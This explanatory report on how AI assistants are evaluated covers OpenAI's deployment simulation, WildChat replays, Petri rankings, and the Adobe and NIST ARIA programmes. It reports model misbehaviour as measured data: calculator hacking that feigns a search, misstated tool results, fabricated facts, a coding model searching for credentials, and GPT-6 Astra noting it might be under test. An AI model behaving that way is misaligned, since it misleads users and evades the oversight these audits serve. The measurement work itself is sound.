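OpenAI has tested whether a company can replay a random sample of real conversations before releasing a model to estimate how common failures will be. Williams and colleagues call this method deployment simulation. They studied it on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, held from August 2025 to March 2026, with four GPT-5-series models.

Researchers draw user messages at random from conversations with the current model and have the new model answer them. An automated audit searches these responses for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers add any that matter to their list. They finalise the grader's instructions for each kind, measure how often it occurs in the responses, and use that rate as a forecast. After the release, they run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

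The conversations come only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They exclude business accounts, temporary chats, developer traffic and conversations with attached files, so the rates may not hold for those. The comparison after release also can't reveal errors in the grader, because the same grader produces both the forecast and the outcome.

For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They later improved the simulation and froze a new set of forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use the April forecasts.

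#### Against the challenge set

The researchers compared the simulation with OpenAI's challenge set on nine kinds of forbidden content over three releases. In 13 cases, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and the challenge set predicted seven (54%).

Three of the challenge set's six misses concerned extremism. Every model had passed every extremism case, so the scores stayed the same when the real rate changed. On the other ten changes, the simulation got the direction right nine times and the challenge set seven times, a much less decisive difference. With small changes included, the simulation got 20 of 27 directions right and the challenge set got 16.

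Williams and colleagues converted challenge scores into rates by fitting a line for each kind of content through the scores and real rates of three earlier models. The table compares some of the resulting estimates for GPT-5.4 with the simulation's forecasts and the rates the grader found in real traffic, all per 100,000 responses. OpenAI's challenge set doesn't cover the last three kinds of misbehaviour.

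| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real traffic | Challenge-set estimate for GPT-5.4 | Simulation forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 23.7 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Help with nonviolent wrongdoing | 13.3 | 0.7 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 18.6 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 47.6 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | – | 198.2 | 206.8 |
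| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | – | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | – | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The challenge-set estimate for nonviolent wrongdoing was 16 times too low because GPT-5.4 had passed every case. The challenge set was more accurate than the simulation for harassment, but the simulation was more accurate for six of the nine kinds of content. Its advantage was barely statistically significant, and the researchers don't treat it as confirmed because they corrected an error in the challenge-set estimates after seeing the outcomes. The forecasts made before the release had shown no significant advantage.

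#### Against a forecast of no change

The simulation's average score was slightly worse than that of a much simpler forecast, which assumes that each rate will stay the same as with the previous model, although the simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. A few common behaviours strongly affected this comparison. The simulation's largest gain over the simpler forecast came from predicting the threefold rise in misstated tool results, and its largest loss was on fabricated facts.

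Rates often change little between releases, so a forecast of no change is hard to beat. The simulation was more accurate than that forecast in only three of the nine cases where the rate changed by a factor of less than 1.5, but in eight of the 11 where it changed by more. A company deciding whether to release a model cares most about large changes, which a forecast of no change can never predict.

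#### The 21-fold miss

The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. The simulation's forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate was 11.0, so the forecast implied a steep fall, when the behaviour actually tripled.

To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-5.4 write new responses in its own real conversations. Neither the model nor the conversations had changed, so any difference between the simulated and real rates had to come from the simulation or from chance. Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main problem was that their software for generating responses differed from ChatGPT's, and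 they have since fixed this.

The typical error was far smaller. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would typically produce a forecast of about 7 or 15. That is accurate enough to tell a common failure from a rare one, but not to detect a 20% improvement.

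### Forecasts after GPT-5.4

The forecast that GPT-5.5 would break the harassment policy in 0.056% of responses remains untested. In July 2026, OpenAI said that it had changed the simulation so much since April that it could not fairly compare the earlier forecasts with what happened.

The July report also gives a forecast of 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 56 per 100,000 for GPT-5.5 in April. Most of this more than sixfold difference probably comes from the change in measurement, because harassment was not among the significant changes when OpenAI simulated both models with the new method.

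OpenAI now compares a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, so that errors they share largely cancel out. It also checks the simulation by re-creating the old model's real traffic. For GPT-5.5, the median error in this check was a factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for behaviour such as deception. OpenAI cautions that its labels may be less precise for rare behaviours, which is to be expected because false flags make up a larger share of all flags when a behaviour is rare.

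For coding agents, whose tools a model has to simulate, OpenAI uses the results mainly to compare models. In the replay of 54,218 coding tasks, OpenAI found serious misbehaviour in 34 of GPT-6 Astra's responses (0.063%) and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's (0.135%). The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but Astra more often mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test, which makes its lower rate harder to interpret. Although Astra's overall rate was lower, one category of misbehaviour, searching for passwords and other credentials, was more common in its responses than in Sol's.

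Simulation can't measure very rare failures. OpenAI puts the limit in its experiments at about one in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a sample of a million has a 90% chance of missing it. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily where failures are likely and then weighting the results to correct for this, as in the airline's stratified sample. Even this would not help with failures that arise from a new ability, such as access to a user's bank account, if no past conversation gives the model a chance to use it.

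Past conversations can also become outdated while the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week with the same model than they changed at the next release. Changes to ChatGPT's system prompt may explain part of this variation. The researchers now think sampling only the most recent conversations might have given better forecasts.

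### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Outside auditors have no access to recent ChatGPT traffic, but they can apply the same method to WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had five OpenAI models write new final responses to about 100,000 of these conversations. They then compared the rates of 19 kinds of misbehaviour in these responses with the rates in OpenAI's private data.

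Although the public conversations were old, estimates based on them were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate in 95% of cases. That margin is wide, but the real rates ranged from around one in 100,000 to more than one in 100, so the estimates could still separate common failures from rare ones. The simulated responses also showed calculator hacking by GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in real use, even though the behaviour did not exist when people wrote the messages.

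For the three models that Williams and colleagues tested both ways, the average error was smaller with recent private conversations (a factor of 1.75) than with WildChat (a factor of 2.44). When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would show more of a given misbehaviour, they were right 64% of the time. An outsider could use such a result to decide what to investigate, but would need other evidence before claiming that one model is safer.

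WildChat worked worst for agent-related behaviour, such as misstating tool results, claiming to have finished a task or promising to work in the background. Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times larger for six categories of this kind than for the others. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations contained at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. An auditor would learn little from them about how often an assistant damages files or makes unauthorised purchases.

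Outsiders also usually can't read a model's private reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only slightly, from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty. A grader can see from the response that the assistant sounded confident, but often needs the reasoning to see that it had doubts.

The validation covers only OpenAI's models, and WildChat's users were talking to ChatGPT. Nobody has shown that WildChat conversations predict failure rates for Claude or Gemini. Anthropic and Google could test this by comparing WildChat results with their own private data and publishing the size of the errors.

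### The same ranking from Petri

Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat conversations to compare 15 models from four companies. They asked GPT-5.4 Thinking to judge whether each response contained any misaligned behaviour, without giving it a list of behaviours to look for. Eleven of the models also appeared in a published chart of results from Petri, the automated auditor that creates situations to provoke serious misbehaviour.

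The rankings from Petri and WildChat were almost identical. Their rank correlation was 0.973, where 1 means the same order, and they agreed on 53 of the 55 pairs of models. This is surprising because Petri generates long, high-stakes scenarios, while WildChat consists mostly of short, ordinary requests.

Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations and don't know which is right. Models that behave well in ordinary conversations may also behave well in dangerous ones, in which case ordinary conversations provide some evidence about serious risks. Alternatively, Petri's overall score may depend largely on common faults, such as invented facts or poor judgement about when to refuse. Both methods would then be measuring general quality, and Petri's score would be weaker evidence about rare, serious misbehaviour than its scenarios suggest.

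Comparing the rankings separately for each kind of behaviour would help to decide between these explanations. If WildChat results also predicted which models deceive or resist oversight in Petri, the first explanation would gain support. Some of the agreement may simply reflect how recent each model is, because the two methods showed similar trends over time. The researchers also had to infer the names of some models in the Petri chart from their release dates, and an OpenAI model judged OpenAI's own products. Using a different judge hardly changed the order, but that judge was also an OpenAI model.

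An auditor could not work out from Petri scores alone how often users meet a failure, even if the scores ranked models in exactly the same order as their failure rates in ordinary use. For example, three models might fail in 10%, 20% and 40% of Petri's scenarios but in 0.01%, 0.02% and 0.03% of ordinary conversations.

### Representative samples and stress tests

The best argument for a representative sample is that it includes situations nobody thought to test. In the airline example, a third of the failures occur in conversations that no builder of a challenge set would choose. OpenAI's automated audit of simulated conversations would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, although no existing test covered it. This is only one success, and the behaviour was fairly common. A representative sample also gives the company a forecast it can check after release, whereas an 18%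 failure rate on a challenge set is not a forecast of ordinary use.

Stress tests, such as challenge sets and Petri's audits, are better for failures that are rare but serious. In a product with 100 million conversations a week, a failure that occurs once in ten million would happen ten times a week. If each one could help somebody build a weapon, the company can't wait for one to appear in a random sample. Past traffic is also a poor guide to an attacker's behaviour, because an attacker who finds a weakness will use it repeatedly. OpenAI describes simulation as a complement to red-teaming and other targeted tests.

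A stress test is better for finding out whether a failure can happen, while a representative sample is better for finding out how often it does. A random sample is of little use for checking whether a failure has been fixed, because it may not include any cases like the original failure.

Whether a new version is better can depend on the kind of test. In OpenAI's July report, GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than GPT-5.5 on the challenge cases for gore, which are difficult requests that OpenAI collected, but the simulation found no significant change for gore in ordinary conversations. For sexual content, the new model did slightly better on the challenge cases, but the simulation forecast a 40% increase in violations in ordinary conversations, from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses. That increase may be due to chance, since OpenAI tested many categories with a lenient threshold and did not correct for the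 number of tests.

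## How do audits combine the methods, and who chooses the cases?

No single set of test cases can show whether a failure is possible, how common it is, whether a repair worked and whether a new version is better. Larger programmes therefore run several kinds of test side by side. In Adobe's unusually well-documented programme for its marketing assistant, the company's own staff choose all the cases.

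### Adobe's assistant

Adobe sorts errors by what the user can do about them. A severity-0 answer looks right but is wrong. A severity-1 answer looks wrong, and rephrasing the question doesn't help. A severity-2 answer also looks wrong, but the user can get a correct answer by rephrasing. Users rarely notice severity-0 errors, so Adobe has people label real conversations to find them.

"Looks wrong" is a subjective standard, since an expert may spot an error a novice would miss. Maharaj and colleagues therefore ask labellers a series of narrower questions and derive the error's severity from the answers. Experts settle disagreements.

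After the assistant's general release in June 2024, traffic outgrew the labelling staff. Instead of drawing conversations purely at random, Adobe now picks a sample that resembles the whole. Software turns each question and its answer into a list of numbers, xᵢ, that represents their meaning. An algorithm then gives each pair a weight, wᵢ, with only *k* weights above zero, and tries to make this quantity as small as possible:

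‖Σ wᵢxᵢ − Σ xᵢ‖²

People label only the *k* pairs with positive weights. If an answer's severity depends roughly linearly on these numbers, the weighted sample has about the same share of each kind of error as the full traffic. In a trial on labelled conversations, estimates from 400 pairs chosen this way were as accurate as estimates from 555 random pairs. That accuracy is an average over all kinds of error, so it doesn't show how well the method estimates severity-0 errors, which may read just like correct answers.

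Adobe uses the labelled sample to estimate how often errors happen. To find new kinds of error, it has in-house experts ask the assistant complex questions and compete on a leaderboard. They flag wrong answers and help trace the cause, such as a failed document search, a fabrication by the model or a gap in the documentation.

Adobe checks new versions on shared sets of real queries. Near the end of each quarter, experts label a fresh sample of traffic, and Adobe splits it between a development set that every team may use and a smaller held-out set for the final check before launch. Adobe adds the new cases to the old ones so that the sets reflect changes in customers' habits. When a team adds a feature, Adobe replays the stored conversations, uses software to find responses that changed, and has people focus their review on those.

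The programme therefore has a separate source of cases for each question. Maharaj and colleagues don't publish the assistant's error rate or the number of failures the experts found, so outsiders can't judge how well it works.

### NIST's three tests of the same applications

In 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency, began a pilot called ARIA, which tried a similar combination on other organisations' products. Five organisations submitted seven applications, as Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025) report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*. The applications had to discuss a television series without spoilers, plan meals or plan trips. These tasks stood in for more serious ones. For example, keeping a plot twist secret is a harmless substitute for protecting personal data.

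For model testing, NIST used short scripts. NIST (2025) lists eight prompts for the meal planner, all about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, with complications such as a nut allergy or a $50 budget. For red-teaming, the nonprofit Humane Intelligence invited any adult living in the United States, and 457 people enrolled (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025, *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*). Participants tried to extract spoilers, forbidden ingredients and false travel advice. In field testing, people used the applications for their own plans and then filled in a questionnaire. Experts labelled conversations from all three kinds of test.

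*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) gives results for three of the applications, based on questionnaires from 19 field testers and 51 red-teamers and on expert labels for 196 sessions. Scores run from 0 to 10, and higher scores mean more risk.

| Application | Scripted prompts | Red-teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
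| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications with one another, because each used a different model for a different task. But the scores for a single application show how much the choice of test matters. An auditor who used only the scripted tests would have found almost nothing wrong with the trip planner and a lot wrong with the meal planner, which did much better in tests with people.

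Greenberg and colleagues suggest three explanations for the meal planner's scores. Users may have missed problems that the experts noticed, the application may handle isolated scripted prompts badly, or the scripts may not resemble real meal planning. Experts answered the same five questions about scripted and field conversations, and their published scores averaged 6.30 for the scripts and 2.84 for the field. Users' inattention can't explain this gap, because experts gave both sets of scores. The scripts or the application's handling of them are more likely causes, though there were so few scripted sessions that chance may also have played a part.

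The television guide scored worse with ordinary users than with people trying to break it because the scores combine several kinds of problem. Field testers found the guide unhelpful and incomplete but reported no spoilers. When experts judged only whether the guide had broken its rules, they scored red-teaming at 5.40 and field testing at 3.26. They also counted it as a violation if the guide was too cautious and withheld permitted information.

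The overall score also depends on how an auditor combines the individual scores. NIST's overall score for each application is the highest of its three, so the meal planner's overall 6.30 comes entirely from the scripts. An average would have been 4.16. Taking the highest score makes sense if a serious problem in any test should worry the reader, but it means the least reliable test can determine the result.

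In its plans for ARIA, NIST says that a large number of field interactions can reveal how often a system affects people for better or worse, but nineteen field testers are too few for that. Grading was also difficult. In 111 of the 741 judgements in the larger of two sets of labels, experts could not decide whether an application had broken a rule.

### Developer, auditor or regulator

A developer can choose cases from its own logs and complaints, so it has the best chance of testing what users really do. But it also benefits most from a good score and can train the assistant on the test. It can do this without dishonesty, because engineers who see the same failures every week will naturally fix those first. Kennedy and colleagues add that in-house red-teams may use the company's own categories of harm, know too much about the product, or have backgrounds too similar to one another to represent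 its users.

An outside auditor has less reason to want a good score, although one hoping for another contract may avoid upsetting the client. The auditor also sees less. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. Without logs, auditors depend on invented scenarios, public chat data and the live product.

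Even an auditor with access to complaints can get a biased sample. If the auditor asks the invented airline for 200 complaints about its assistant, the airline can hand over the mildest. The auditor should instead get a numbered list of all complaints, draw 200 numbers at random and ask for those files. To check that the list is complete, the auditor can have volunteers file a few complaints beforehand and see whether those complaints appear on it.

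A regulator with the legal power to do so can demand records and give every company the same cases, which makes the results comparable. But companies have a strong incentive to prepare for an official test, and a public body may be slow to replace a test that companies have learned to pass. A regulator may also concentrate on breaches of the law and overlook lawful failures that still cause problems for users, such as refusing to answer simple questions.

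Several parties can share the choice of cases. The airline could supply the complete list of complaints, the auditor could draw the sample and write hidden variants, and a regulator could require certain topics. The airline would then contribute its knowledge of what goes wrong without deciding which failures the audit considers.

### Reusing a secret test

Auditors often spend months on a test and use it once. If they publish it for others to use, developers can train models on it. In *AI Evaluation Authorities*, Chadda, McGregor and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid both problems with an earlier audit of RoBERTa, a family of language models. The audit had examined how well the models pick out names in text, and whether they recognise personal names common in some languages better than those common in others.

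The researchers turned this audit into a service. A developer submits a model, and the service runs it on a protected collection of names and returns only summary results. The developer might learn that the model does badly on Somali names without learning which names were tested. In a demonstration, the service compared three publicly available models.

Chadda and colleagues also explain how an incident could become part of such a test. Facebook's moderation system had failed to flag propaganda for the militant group al-Shabaab in Arabic, Somali and Kiswahili. The researchers suspect that name recognition caused the failure, though they had no access to Facebook's system. A team could collect posts that the system should have flagged, add them to the protected data, and use them to test later versions and competing products. The researchers only outline this procedure, so their study doesn't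 show that it prevents incidents.

Secrecy makes faults harder to repair, because engineers can't see the exact failures. It is also incomplete, because a developer that can submit as often as it likes can learn something even from summary scores. Suppose a developer submits 20 equally good versions of a model to a secret test of 100 cases, and each version has an 80% chance of passing any case. By luck alone, the best of the 20 will score about 87%. The service therefore needs to limit submissions and keep some cases for a final run.

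Tests of a deployed assistant are harder to keep secret from its maker, because the assistant usually runs on the company's own servers and the company receives every message the auditor sends. The auditor can either use each secret case only once or rely on the company's promise not to look at it.

NIST's AITE programme, which began in August 2026, keeps its test data away from developers by testing models in an isolated environment. *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026) reports that the programme's initial focus is image analysis. This kind of test protects the data better but leaves out the search tools, filters and instructions of a finished product.

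### What rules and standards ask for

Two European texts describe testing in some detail. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a code of practice that developers of general-purpose AI models can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers may show compliance in other ways instead. The chapter covers large-scale dangers such as help with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and its drafters expected it to apply to only 5 to 15 companies.

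*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) governs the yearly independent audits of very large online platforms and search engines. Its recitals, which explain the rules, mention chat functions built on language models. Neither text would require the airline to test its refund assistant.

The code requires companies to test their safeguards under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking, and to run open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour. The platform regulation's recitals call for tests of algorithmic systems and give adversarial testing as one example, so the auditor can choose another kind.

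*Realistic scenarios.* The code requires tests to match the expected use of the model, including its tools and surrounding software. Companies must also write scenarios for each major risk, but these describe how harm could occur and need not involve a simulated user. For platforms, the recitals suggest testing in simulated environments or on the live system.

The code requires companies to consider serious incidents and near misses when they list a model's risks. It suggests incident databases as a possible source of information and user feedback as a way to monitor a model after release. It does not call for turning each incident into a regression test. Duties to report incidents are separate.

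The code largely leaves the choice of cases to developers and their outside evaluators. Developers must give the EU's AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the office can ask for more. If a model failed 10% of the cases in a test, there would be a 59% chance that five random samples included no failures.

The code recommends giving outside evaluators at least 20 business days for most tests. Companies that sign it may not store or analyse these evaluators' test inputs and outputs without permission, or train on them. Charnock and colleagues object that the code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice.

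The platform regulation protects the auditor's independence more strongly. The platform hires the auditor but must not influence the choice of methods, and it must provide data, test environments and staff to explain its systems. Under the recitals, auditors should aim for representative samples and justify their size and selection in the report, but the audit criteria should be based on the benchmarks the platform uses to monitor its own compliance. An auditor may therefore choose the cases freely while the platform strongly influences what counts as a pass.

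NIST's guidance is voluntary. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes a draft on automated benchmarks that the agency opened for comment in early 2026. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a second draft, published in August, which offers a four-stage method for organisations to design their own assessments. Organisations that follow this method still have to decide which events and tools suit their purpose.

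International guidance also leaves much of the choice open. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, does not cover red-teaming, building new tests or interpreting results. The software-testing standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119-4 describes scenario testing, pairwise coverage and error guessing (using experience to predict faults), but a tester can apply all three correctly and still leave out the situation that causes most of the harm.

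### Matching the claim to the test

Since the rules leave so much open, auditors have to report how they chose the cases. The table shows which cases suit each claim and the minimum a report should disclose.

| Claim | Suitable cases | Source and selection rule | Product version and interface | Runs per case | Grader accuracy and exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The failure can happen | Scenario, challenge case or complaint | Where the case came from and how many others the auditor tried | The version and interface that failed | Failures and total attempts | Who confirmed the failure; any discarded runs |
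| It happens this often | Random or weighted sample of real conversations | Dates, number of conversations and each one's chance of selection | All versions and interfaces in the sample | Usually one; more if replaying conversations | Missed failures and false alarms on similar traffic; users and conversations left out |
| It has been fixed | Original case, hidden variants and controls | The original report and how the auditor wrote and divided the variants | Versions before and after the repair, through the same interface | Enough to detect the old failure rate | Error rates on both versions; cases the auditor could not reconstruct |
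| This version is better | The same held-out cases for both versions | Whose failures supplied the cases and whether developers saw them | Both versions, dates and the shared interface | The same number for each version | Error rates on each version; cases dropped after the results |

An auditor who claims a version is better should say whether the cases were ordinary conversations or attacks, since the two can give different results.

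An adequate report on how often the invented airline's assistant makes errors could be short. Suppose the assistant had 19,400 website conversations in the first week of November, all with the same version. The auditor excluded 400 in languages the reviewers could not read, drew 2,000 of the remaining 19,000 at random and found six wrong answers about the airline's policies. A second check confirmed all six. The reviewers also caught 47 of the 50 known errors that the auditor had added to the conversations they reviewed.

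The observed rate is 0.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.1% to 0.7%. Correcting for errors the reviewers missed raises the estimate to 0.32%. The result doesn't cover the airline's phone app or the 400 excluded conversations, and the auditor would need a new sample after the next update.
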